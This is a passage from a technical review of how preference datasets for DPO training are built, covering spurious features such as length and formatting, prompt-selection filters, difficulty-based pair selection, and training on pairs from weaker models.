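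Some pairs fail in practice. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), preferring the responses of a 7-billion-parameter ZeroSearch model to those of the 3-billion-parameter version didn't improve a stronger student. The paper's suggested explanation is that the two models had trained on tasks of different difficulty and so had improved in different ways. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers most pairs of teachers but not all. Other pairs succeed, including on reasoning tasks, where *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports similar results from weak and strong generators.

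### Guessing the label from style

Curci and colleagues start from features, which are yes-or-no properties of a response. The trained model should learn to prefer some of them, such as correctness, and ignore the spurious ones, such as the use of bullet points. A generator's propensity for a feature is the share of its responses that have it.

Suppose the model that writes the chosen responses uses bullet points in 80% of them, and the model that writes the rejected responses uses them in 30%. Someone who can see only the bullet points guesses that the response with them is the chosen one, and tosses a coin if both or neither have them. If the models sample independently, only the chosen response has bullet points in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and the guess is right. Only the rejected response has them in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, and the guess is wrong. Half of the coin tosses in the remaining 38%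 succeed, so the guess is right in 56% + 19% = 75% of all pairs.

For the general formula, let $f(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Count a right guess as 1, a wrong one as 0 and a coin toss as ½. In every pair, this score equals $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(f(y_c) - f(y_r))$. The average of $f$ over a model's responses is its propensity, so the average score is

$$\text{Acc}_f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

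where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the propensities of the two models. The absolute value covers features that are more common in rejected responses, for which one simply reverses the guess. Curci and colleagues assume independent sampling, but this derivation doesn't need it. The formula still holds if some prompts push both models toward bullet points.

A spurious feature is harmless in this sense only if both models show it equally often, which is rare. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that identified with 97.1% accuracy which of five chat models had written a text. Even for two sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Shuffling the words of each response barely lowered accuracy, so much of the signal must lie in word choice, which reveals little about whether an answer is correct. In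 single-pair data, recognizing which model wrote a response is enough to know its label.

Response length is the easiest trait to measure. In the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs that Curci and colleagues generated, the chosen response was the longer one 81 to 87% of the time. But when Geng and colleagues paired a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, the chosen responses were shorter on average (709 tokens, against 777 for the rejected ones), perhaps because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit.

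For two OLMo 2 pairs, length was a poor predictor of the label, since the chosen response was longer in 44 to 48% of cases. But formatting can still predict the label. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on 11 formatting features of answers to mathematics problems, such as bold text and the marker before the final answer. On a measure of how reliably it ranks a chosen response above a rejected one, the classifier scored 83% for an OLMo 2 pair and 100% for one other pair.

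### Opposite habits in different domains

A dataset can look balanced overall and still be badly biased within each domain. Suppose half the prompts are mathematics and half are chat. The model behind the chosen responses uses bold text in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its chat answers, and the model behind the rejected responses does the reverse. Both use bold text in half their responses, so the overall gap is zero and bold text predicts the label with 50% accuracy. Within mathematics, however, the gap is +0.6, and within chat it is −0.6. Someone who guesses that bold responses were chosen in mathematics and plain responses were chosen in chat will label 80% of responses correctly.

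The trained model can learn this rule because the prompt shows the domain. An audit that reports one figure for a whole dataset can therefore miss the problem. The reassuring length figures for the OLMo 2 pairs are averages of this kind, so they don't rule out opposite gaps in different domains.

### Why more data does not help

Collecting more pairs helps average out a labeller's random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a propensity gap, which is a lasting difference between two models and so appears in every new batch. In the bullet-point example, the accuracy of the guess would typically fall within about 3 points of 75% with 100 pairs, and within a tenth of a point with 200,000. More data therefore makes the shortcut easier to detect, both for a statistician and for the model in training.

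The same is true in the logistic regression. The error part of $v$ is a fixed direction that depends on the two teachers, and training the student on more inputs doesn't remove it. Geng and colleagues show that the student can still benefit if training stops early and the teachers' errors are unrelated to its own. Their theorem therefore allows for systematic bias in the dataset.

### When a pool of models removes the bias

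In a pooled dataset, the two generators change from one pair to the next. Each pair contributes its own propensity gap, so the accuracy of the guess depends on the average gap, signs included:

$$\overline{\text{Acc}}_f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p_f(\theta_c) - p_f(\theta_r)\,]\,\big|$$

Here $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the generators of a pair's chosen and rejected responses, and $p_f$ is a generator's propensity for feature $f$.

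Suppose that model A uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and model B in 30%, and that their responses are equally good. A judge who looks only at quality will choose A's response half of the time. The chosen model's bullet-point rate minus the rejected model's is +0.5 in half of the pairs and −0.5 in the other half. The average difference is zero, so bullet points don't predict which response is chosen. Even two models are enough to achieve this if each one's responses are chosen equally often.

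The swapping has to happen within each domain, though. If one pair of models writes all the mathematics responses and a different pair writes all the chat responses, each domain still has the full single-pair bias, even though the dataset has four generators.

Curci and colleagues' argument that the bias vanishes rests on two premises, one of which is that the spurious feature is uncorrelated with quality across the pool. If model A is better than B and wins 70% of the time, the average gap in bullet-point use between chosen and rejected responses is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2, and guessing the chosen response from bullet points is right in 60% of pairs. This happens even if the judge makes no mistakes, because the better model uses more bullet points. Curci and colleagues acknowledge that pooling can't remove such a correlation, for instance if stronger models tend to write longer answers.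 In their baseline, a pooled and judged OLMo 2 dataset, the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs, much closer to half than in the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs.

The other premise, that the judge ignores spurious features, is false for many judges. Suppose two models each use bullet points in half of their responses. In half of the pairs, only one response has them. If the judge picks that response 70% of the time, bullet points predict the label with an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 60%, even though the models have identical propensities. The pooled formula would give 50%, because it doesn't account for a preference that acts on individual responses.

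*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how strong such preferences are in practice. A language model rewrote responses to exaggerate one trait while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Reward models and judges then compared the two versions, as did three people per pair. The models favoured the version with list formatting in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%. Across five traits, they contradicted the human majority 39.4% of the time.

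The size of the length bias depends on the judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that judges from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families favoured longer responses by 9.1, 11.2 and 5.9 percentage points, while the Skywork reward model showed no significant preference. It is therefore worth testing a judge for length bias before using it.

It isn't always clear that a feature is spurious, either. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested disagreed with people least often about list formatting, in about 15% of cases, because people also liked lists. If readers find lists easier to use, a preference for them is partly a preference for better responses. The propositions assume that features are already divided into useful and spurious ones, so the builder has to decide which are which.

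### From the dataset to the trained model

The propositions describe only the dataset, so they don't reveal how much a model trained on it will rely on bullet points when correctness also predicts the label. A shortcut also doesn't have to lower benchmark scores, since a correct answer with needless bullet points is still correct. In the training runs by Curci and colleagues, single-pair data did worse than pooled and judged data, which fits the theory. But they didn't manipulate the spurious features directly, so the runs don't prove that these features caused the difference.

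Work on DPO itself comes closer to providing the missing link. According to *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya and colleagues traced a model's reliance on spurious features to the average spurious bias in the data and the correlation between spurious features and those that matter. These roughly match the propensity gap and the correlation with quality that can remain after pooling.

A nearly balanced dataset does not guarantee a balanced model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Park and colleagues about the score that a DPO-trained model implicitly gives to responses. This score was only weakly correlated with length on the kind of data the model had trained on, but substantially correlated with length on responses the model wrote after training.

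## Experiments on which prompts to reuse

Existing collections contain more prompts than most builders can answer and judge, so they have to choose how many and which ones to use. Several groups have compared prompt sets while keeping the generators, the judge and the training method the same.

### More prompts or more pairs

Tülu 3 trained its 8B SFT model on 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of a preference dataset in which every pair had a different prompt. Several benchmark scores rose noticeably as the dataset grew.

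They then enlarged UltraFeedback without adding prompts, by forming more pairs from the four responses that each prompt already had. This gave versions with 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. The models trained on the smallest and largest versions had similar average scores, despite the sixfold difference in the number of pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval, GSM8K (school mathematics) and DROP (reading comprehension) fell slightly as prompts were repeated more often.

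The extra pairs contain no new text. If a dataset includes all six pairs from four ranked responses, the second-best response is chosen twice and rejected once, and the third-best is chosen once and rejected twice, so much of the training on these two responses cancels out.

Whether the model has already seen a prompt during SFT seems to matter much less. In the comparison mentioned earlier, unused prompts did slightly better than 100,000 prompts from the SFT data; the unused prompts came from the same collections, but the developers had left them out. With WildChat, however, adding only the reused prompts gave a better average than adding both reused and unused ones. This fits the final 8B mix, which leaves out the unused WildChat prompts.

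The developers also published average scores for 14 mixes of prompt sources. A single source scored 60.54, and the best mix, with five sources, scored 62.27. Three mixes with six sources scored between 61.17 and 61.99, so adding sources doesn't always help. The ranking is not very reliable, because mixes next to each other in it differ by at most 0.3 points, about as much as the 8B SFT scores varied between random seeds.

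Prompts written for a particular skill don't always improve it. Persona prompts with constraints raised the IFEval score from 72.1 to 79.1, but persona prompts for mathematics and code did not improve the benchmarks they targeted, and both of those sets lowered the overall average.

### Choosing prompts by how much the scores vary

The Tülu 3 experiments compare whole sources. He and colleagues selected individual prompts, using the scores of the responses. They had five different models respond to each prompt and a judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, score each response from 0 to 9. Then they computed the variance of the five scores:

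$$v = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}(s_j - \bar{s})^2$$

where $s_j$ is the score of response $j$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average. They sorted the prompts into a low band (variance of at most 1.5), a middle band (above 1.5 and up to 3) and a high band (above 3), and trained a model on pairs from each.

Suppose the five responses to the Moon prompt score 8, 7, 7, 6 and 7. The average is 7 and the variance is 0.4, so the prompt falls in the low band. For the prompt "How do I get rid of a mole?", three models write about skin and two about lawns. A judge who assumes the user means skin scores the responses 8, 8, 7, 3 and 4. The average is 6 and the variance is 4.4, so this prompt falls in the high band. A pair from it would mostly teach the model which meaning of "mole" the judge assumed.

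Low-variance prompts did best. Compared with higher-variance prompts, they raised the score by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 points on Arena-Hard. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge compares the model's answers with a GPT-4 model's answers on 805 instructions, while Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult user prompts. Low-variance prompts also beat prompts that two language models had given top marks for clarity, specificity and coherence, by 2.2 points on average. Response scores were therefore a better guide to which prompts to reuse than language models' ratings of the prompts alone.

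The variance filter restricts the pairs as well as the prompts. If two of the five scores differ by 4 points, the variance is at least 1.6, so no low-variance prompt can supply a pair with a gap of more than 3. He and colleagues found separately that training on pairs with large gaps gives worse results, so part of the gain may come from avoiding those pairs. In another experiment, they added the variance filter after restricting the pairs to moderate gaps and high scores. The average over five benchmarks still rose from 44.61 to 45.68, which leaves a gain of about one point from the choice of prompts.

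The filter can also remove good prompts. Suppose a judge gives 8 points for a correct solution to a mathematics problem and 2 for a wrong one. If four of the five models solve it, the variance is 5.76, well into the high-variance band. Only problems that all five models solve or all five fail would pass. When He and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, low-variance prompts again did best on every benchmark except Eurus, a collection of mostly mathematics, code and reasoning tests. The removal of problems that only some models solve may explain this exception.

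They also compared single-turn prompts with multi-turn conversations. The multi-turn prompts added 0.7 points on the second turn of MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, and nothing on single-turn benchmarks. This is weak evidence against multi-turn prompts, because most of the benchmarks don't test conversation. The data may also be noisy. In one example from the paper's appendix, the assistant answers two questions about marketing with the same remark about lemon juice, and the model has to continue from there.

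### Choosing prompts by their worst response

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, also judged prompts by their responses, but the responses came from the model they were about to train. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 WildChat prompts, at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95. A reward model scored them, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. The method, called RIP, then kept a prompt only if it met all of these conditions:

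- The rejected response scored above the median for rejected responses.
- The rejected response was longer than the median.
- The gap between the chosen and rejected scores was smaller than the median.

The reasoning is that an unclear prompt leads to some poor responses and a wide range of quality. Of the prompts, 4,538 (23%) passed. If the three conditions were independent, about 12.5% would have passed, so the conditions partly select the same prompts.

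| Training prompts | Number | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| No filter, less extreme rejected response | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Prompts that a 405B model called useful | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

RIP has a large lead on AlpacaEval 2, but on Arena-Hard it is only 1.1 points ahead of the filter that used a large model to judge whether each prompt was useful. The second row is a control that keeps every prompt but pairs the best response with one from the bottom quarter instead of the very worst. This change alone gave more than half of RIP's gain on Arena-Hard and almost three quarters of its gain on WildBench, which uses real user requests. Much of the benefit on those two benchmarks could therefore come from better pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, changing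 the rejected response made no difference, so the choice of prompts probably matters more there.

The results also hold for a larger model. When Yu and colleagues filtered 40,000 prompts for Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct, the Arena-Hard score rose from 70.5 without the filter to 82.9 with it. Using the 8B model's responses to choose the prompts gave 76.7, about half of the gain, with much less compute needed for sampling.

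RIP removes many bad prompts. GPT-4 and a large Llama model both rated 22.9% of the prompts as low quality before filtering and 8.9% after. RIP also removed every prompt that the researchers had classed as unsafe, because refusals are short and get low scores. A model trained on the remaining prompts therefore gets no training in telling a good refusal from a bad one, and a builder who wants to train that skill has to add unsafe prompts back.

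In this experiment, a smaller set of better prompts gave the best results, whereas the Tülu 3 developers found that more prompts helped. The results are compatible because the Tülu 3 developers varied the amount of data without selecting better prompts. Yu and colleagues also saw scores rise and then level off as they added unfiltered prompts.

### Easy pairs or hard pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that difficult examples make training worse, which seems to contradict the preference for small gaps. Their measure of difficulty applies to a whole pair, so the same prompt can be easy with one pair of responses and difficult with another.

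To measure it, they split the dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on each half, and computed its loss on each pair in the other half. They repeated this with three random splits, training six models in total, and averaged the three losses for each pair. A loss above 0.69, the value before any training, means a model trained on other pairs leans toward the rejected response. The ranking of pairs by loss was fairly stable and closely matched the order in which models learned the pairs during training.

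Across four models trained on the binarized UltraFeedback, including the difficult half of the pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. The paper's main benchmark table shows larger gains for some models, but its scores for plain DPO come from an earlier paper. Leaving out the difficult pairs helped about as much whether the easy ones came in random order or from easiest to hardest.

Difficult pairs may do harm because their labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset, which did not prevent the decline. They concluded that the pairs exceed the model's capacity. But the test can't rule out that the two responses in some pairs are equally good, because the labels of such pairs are random and remain random when reversed.

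Better evidence for their explanation comes from training Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The 3B model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the pairs, and the 14B model did best on the easiest 81%. If the difficult pairs' labels were all random, we wouldn't expect a larger model to benefit from more of them.

Keeping the easiest pairs can also reinforce biases in the data. A pair is easy if patterns learned from other pairs predict its label, and those patterns can include spurious features. If the chosen response is usually longer, for example, pairs in which it is shorter will tend to look difficult, and the filter will remove examples that counteract the length bias. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses, possibly because of bias in the data.

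### Where the criteria agree and conflict

| | Variance filter | RIP | Easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | He and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
| Who writes the responses | five different models | the model to be trained | the dataset's original generators |
| What the filter measures | spread of five scores | score and length of the worst response, gap to the best | loss of a model trained on other pairs |
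| Vague prompt with very uneven responses | removes | removes | may keep |
| Prompt with uniformly poor responses | keeps | removes | may keep |
| Two good responses that are hard to tell apart | keeps | usually keeps | probably removes |

The last row shows the main conflict. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues) notes the same contradiction in the wider literature, where some studies favour large gaps between the chosen and rejected scores and others favour small ones.

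Part of the conflict may come from how each group formed its pairs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 64 responses are on average about 4.7 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for two random responses. So even a "small" gap in RIP can be a clear difference. In the binarized UltraFeedback, the randomly drawn rejected response can be nearly as good as the chosen one. Both filters may therefore favor pairs with a clear but not extreme difference, RIP by removing pairs that differ too much and the easiest-half filter by removing pairs that differ too little. No experiment here tests this directly, since nobody applied both filters to the same pairs.

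Low variance also doesn't show whether the five responses are good or bad. Scores of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2 have the same variance as those for the Moon prompt. RIP avoids this problem by requiring the rejected response to be good. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) also considers quality and variability together.

The right difficulty also depends on the training method. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* reports that the hardest examples gave the largest gains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how each scores relative to the others. The paper measures difficulty by how well the model does over repeated attempts before this training. A problem that a model usually fails can still have a clear right answer, so this result doesn't contradict the one for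 DPO.

The experiments agree more closely on which model's responses to use. Gao and colleagues found that selecting pairs for a 7B model with the help of a 3B model worked moderately well, but not as well as using the 7B model itself. RIP showed the same pattern at 8B and 70B. Filtering with a small model can save money but lower quality somewhat, and a list of "good prompts" published for one model may not be the best list for another.

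### Benchmark questions in old collections

Reused prompts can include benchmark questions, as the overlap between ShareGPT and AlpacaEval showed. Sampling new responses removes any leaked answers, but the model still trains on the exact questions. This overlap can also distort experiments on prompt selection. He and colleagues used ShareGPT prompts and measured part of their gain on AlpacaEval 2. If their filter happened to keep more of the overlapping prompts, the score would rise even if the prompts were no better.

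Dataset builders usually check for overlap between training prompts and benchmark questions by searching for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A program converts the text to lower case, strips the punctuation and stores every n-gram in the benchmark questions. It then flags any training prompt that contains a stored n-gram. The builder removes the flagged prompts, ideally before sampling new responses.

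Choosing n involves a trade-off. A 20-word question contains eight runs of 13 words. Changing the tenth word breaks all eight, so a search for 13-word runs finds no match, but a search for 8-word runs still finds five. A question with only nine words has no 13-word run, so it needs a shorter n or a comparison of the full text.

However, short runs produce false alarms. The Moon prompt begins with the eight words "Explain to a ten-year-old, in under 100 words", and a benchmark question about volcanoes could begin the same way. To avoid removing the Moon prompt for this reason, the program can calculate what share of the benchmark question's words are in shared runs. If the volcano question has 22 words and only those 8 match, the share is 36%, and with a threshold of 50% the program would keep the prompt.

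This kind of search misses paraphrases and translations. Comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, can catch some of them. But it also flags different questions on the same topic, so someone has to review the matches.

### Duplicate prompts

The same prompt often appears in several collections, partly because newer collections include older ones. For example, a builder who combines UltraFeedback with ShareGPT may include many ShareGPT prompts twice. Given the Tülu 3 result on repeated prompts, the second copy will probably add little, but the builder still has to sample and label responses for it.

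Exact copies are easy to find by comparing the text after removing differences in spacing and capitalization, but near-duplicates are harder to find. Yu and colleagues removed around 70,000 requests (roughly a quarter of their WildChat data) that began with the same instructions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Such requests can end differently, so an exact comparison would treat them as separate prompts.

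In another part of their study, Yu and colleagues had a model write new prompts and discarded any whose ROUGE-L similarity to an existing prompt reached 0.7. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. Comparing every pair of prompts this way takes a lot of computation in large collections, since 200,000 prompts make about 20 billion pairs. Builders can instead use MinHash, which reduces each prompt's set of n-grams to a short signature. The share of matching entries in two signatures estimates how much the sets overlap, and an index of the signatures limits the comparison to likely duplicates.

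Duplicates should be removed before any filtering by difficulty. If one copy of a pair is in the half used for training and the other is in the half used for measuring loss, the model has already been trained on the answer and the pair looks easy. The filter would then favour pairs because they are repeated.

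## Experiments on which models write the responses

After choosing the prompts, the builder has to decide which models answer them. Tülu 3 used a large pool of models with a judge. Dolci Think DPO used a much cheaper method, a single pair of models with the larger model's response always chosen. Two groups compared these approaches on the same prompts. Geng and colleagues found that two small models did as well as the judged pool, but Curci and colleagues found that single pairs did much worse.

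### Learning from responses weaker than the model's own

The argument for using small models to generate responses is Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis. When the chosen responses are no better than what the trained model already writes, imitating them would not help. According to the hypothesis, preference training on such pairs can still raise the model above the level of the chosen responses, as long as they are better than the rejected ones in some way the model can learn from. The "delta" is this difference in quality.

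One experiment tested the idea by removing every response by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or WizardLM-70B from UltraFeedback. The 14 remaining generators all had lower Chatbot Arena ratings than the two Llama chat models to be trained, a 3B and an 8B. Both models got worse with SFT on the chosen responses and better with DPO. The 8B model's average score fell from 63.9 to 56.1 with SFT, and rose from 63.9 to 64.5 with DPO. Its IFEval score fell by 18 points with SFT.

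The generators were weak, but GPT-4 had ranked their responses, so this experiment doesn't show that a strong judge is unnecessary. Another experiment, which used no judge, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 50,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 SFT data. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, it fell to 63.2, so the direction of the preference seems to matter, although differences this small are close to what a new random seed can produce.

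### A difference of one bold section

Geng and colleagues also tested the hypothesis on the number of bold section headings in a response. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write responses with an exact number of headings, checked the counts automatically, and trained the same model on 16,384 examples.

| Training | Headings in the training responses | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|---|
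| None | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 in the chosen, 2 in the rejected | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 in the chosen, 3 in the rejected | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 in both | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings made it write fewer headings than before. Training it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two made it write 81 headings, far more than in any training response. In one example, it put almost every word in bold.

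The result supports the hypothesis, but it should also worry anyone who builds single-pair data, because bold headings are a typical spurious feature. A consistent difference of one heading was enough to produce an absurd habit. Real datasets are less uniform, so the effect would probably be weaker.

A theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows why the model overshoots. Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_c$ and the rejected ones, independently, from a distribution $\pi_r$. The model that minimizes the DPO loss is then

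$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Take a question with one right and one wrong answer. The chosen generator is right 60% of the time, the rejected generator 40%, and the model before training 70%. With $\beta = 1$, the right answer gets a weight of (0.6/0.4) × 0.7 = 1.05 and the wrong one (0.4/0.6) × 0.3 = 0.2, so the trained model is right 84% of the time. It now beats both generators and its former self. With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, and the ideal solution is right more than 99.9% of the time. (Actual training stops long before it gets there.)

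The same arithmetic applies if the 60% and 40% are rates of bullet points. DPO amplifies any difference between the chosen and rejected responses, whether or not the difference is useful.

### Two small models against the Tülu 3 pool

For their main experiment, Geng and colleagues kept the prompts of the Tülu 3 8B mix and replaced all the responses. They removed about 6,000 repeated prompts, which left 264,806. They then built three datasets, each with responses from two neighbouring sizes of one model family, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset. The table compares these datasets with the original data.

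| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Average over six safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 12.2 | 71.3 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 | 72.5 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 | 75.0 | 89.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 | 78.6 | 85.5 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 32.8 | 80.4 | 87.3 |

Data from the best small pair beat the original data by 0.4 points on average, with no judge and about 6% of the computation for generating responses. Nearly all of that lead comes from AlpacaEval 2. Over the other ten benchmarks, the models trained on the two datasets both average 66.1. The result is closer to a tie, which is still remarkable given how much less computation the small pair needed.

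In some pairs, the 3B model answers correctly and the 1.5B model does not. In one, a pupil brings 30 cupcakes to a class of 27 pupils, a teacher and an assistant, and three pupils are ill. The 3B model counts 26 people and answers that four cupcakes are left. The 1.5B model leaves out the two adults and answers six. In other pairs, the larger model gives more detail, or explains an answer that the smaller one only states.

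A larger model can still be worse in some respects. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests) than Qwen 2.5 1.5B, scoring 57.6 on three tests of resistance compared with 71.1 for the smaller model. After a model was trained to prefer the 3B model's responses, its score on the same tests fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts may be partly responsible, as Geng and colleagues suspect. But labeling by size favors the larger model's responses even in the respects where that model is worse.

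### How good the chosen responses have to be

The Tülu 3 pool did write better chosen responses. GPT-4o rated them 4.44 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.98 for those by Qwen 2.5 3B. To find out why this didn't matter, Geng and colleagues formed all 21 possible pairs from seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. They had each pair answer 100,000 of the Tülu 3 prompts, then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each of the 21 datasets.

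Scores rose with the average difference between the chosen and rejected ratings until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The average difference is larger than that in the original Tülu 3 data and in the data from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B.

The quality of the chosen responses mattered mainly when it was low. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scores 11.4 points below the trained model, gave smaller gains as the chosen generator than the size of the difference would predict. Once the chosen generator was about as good as the trained model, a better one added little. This was true even though the comparison uses the best partner for each chosen generator, which should favour the large models because they have more partners to pick from.

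Two of the 21 datasets made the trained model worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that even the rejected responses were far better than anything the trained model could write, and that it therefore learned to avoid good answers.

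*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reaches a different conclusion with the same starting model. The researchers collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a reward model. When the worst response was always the rejected one, using the best response as the chosen one instead of the second-worst raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the best response was always the chosen one, the score ranged only from 33.6 to 36.5, depending on which response was rejected.

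A better chosen response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so the researchers tested the two effects separately. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, while using better chosen responses with roughly the same gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

The two findings may be compatible. AlpacaEval 2 scores depend heavily on how a response reads, and scores on the other benchmarks changed much less. On GSM8K, for instance, using the best response as the chosen one instead of the second-worst added only 1.1 points. Many of the UltraFeedback responses also came from 2023 models, so the lower-ranked ones may fall below the level at which quality stops mattering in the Qwen experiment. Even pairing the second-worst responses with the worst doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 25.8, as the delta learning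 hypothesis would predict.

The source of the rejected responses also matters. If they come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the theorem's formula reduces to $\pi_c$, so the trained model can at best reproduce the chosen responses. The experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* are consistent with this. When the chosen responses stayed fixed and the trained model generated new rejected ones throughout training, DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 35.8 from SFT on the chosen responses. Poor chosen responses would be a much bigger problem in this setting than in a dataset where a weaker model writes the rejected ones.

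Small amounts of on-policy data helped most when the chosen responses were strong. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 with strong chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with weak ones. The TruthfulQA score fell by about two points in the dataset with strong chosen responses.

### Weak pairs for reasoning

*Decomposing the Delta* tested whether a reasoning model can improve by training on solutions from weaker models. It trained Nemotron-8B on preference pairs for 16,500 mathematics problems. One dataset paired correct with incorrect solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The other paired solutions by s1-7B with solutions by s1-3B, two small reasoning models, without checking any answers. DPO improved Nemotron-8B by a similar amount with either dataset, but SFT on the s1-7B solutions made it worse.

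The researchers then kept s1-3B for the rejected responses and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but scores on science and code, which the training data didn't cover, kept improving. A single average over many benchmarks could hide this difference. But the models that wrote the chosen responses came from two families, and one of these models was Nemotron-8B itself, so they differed in more than strength.

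The most puzzling result is that a model improved at mathematics even when it was trained to prefer wrong solutions to right ones. The datasets paired solutions by one model, Nemotron-4B, in every combination of right and wrong. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training, and between 71.9% and 73.0% after training on each dataset.

*Decomposing the Delta* concludes that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than from the answer. That doesn't fully explain why training also helped when the same model wrote both solutions and both were correct, since there is no evident reason for the chosen solution to be better reasoned. Some of the improvement may come from preference training on mathematics itself, regardless of which solution is labeled as chosen. This effect may be specific to reasoning models, because reversing the labels removed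 the gain in the experiments on chat models.

In single-pair data, a judge can also help select pairs without deciding their labels. When a language model rated the solutions by s1-32B and s1-3B, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest quality differences worked about as well as training on all 16,500. The most consistently effective selection criterion was how well each step followed from the previous one.

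### Single pairs against judged data

Curci and colleagues started from the preference mix for the smallest OLMo 2 model, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts, had five different pairs of models write new responses, and always labeled the larger model's response as chosen. They then trained the same OLMo 2 model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, which had averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks before preference training.

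| Preference data | Change in average, in points | Pairs in which the chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Original, many models and a judge | +4.80 | 55% |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 | 81% |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 | 82% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 | 44% |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 | 87% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 | 48% |

The single pairs average −0.14, so generating the responses and training on them did not improve average performance on these benchmarks. The original data improved instruction following by 7.8 points and school mathematics by 6.3.

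Six other chat models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, showed a similar but weaker pattern. The original data improved all of them, by 0.5 to 3.8 points on seven benchmarks, while data from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B improved three and harmed three. Two other datasets improved Mistral-7B-Instruct more than the original data did. The original data added 0.52 points, choosing OLMo 2 32B responses over 1B responses added 0.53, and choosing Gemma 2 27B responses over 9B responses added 0.80.

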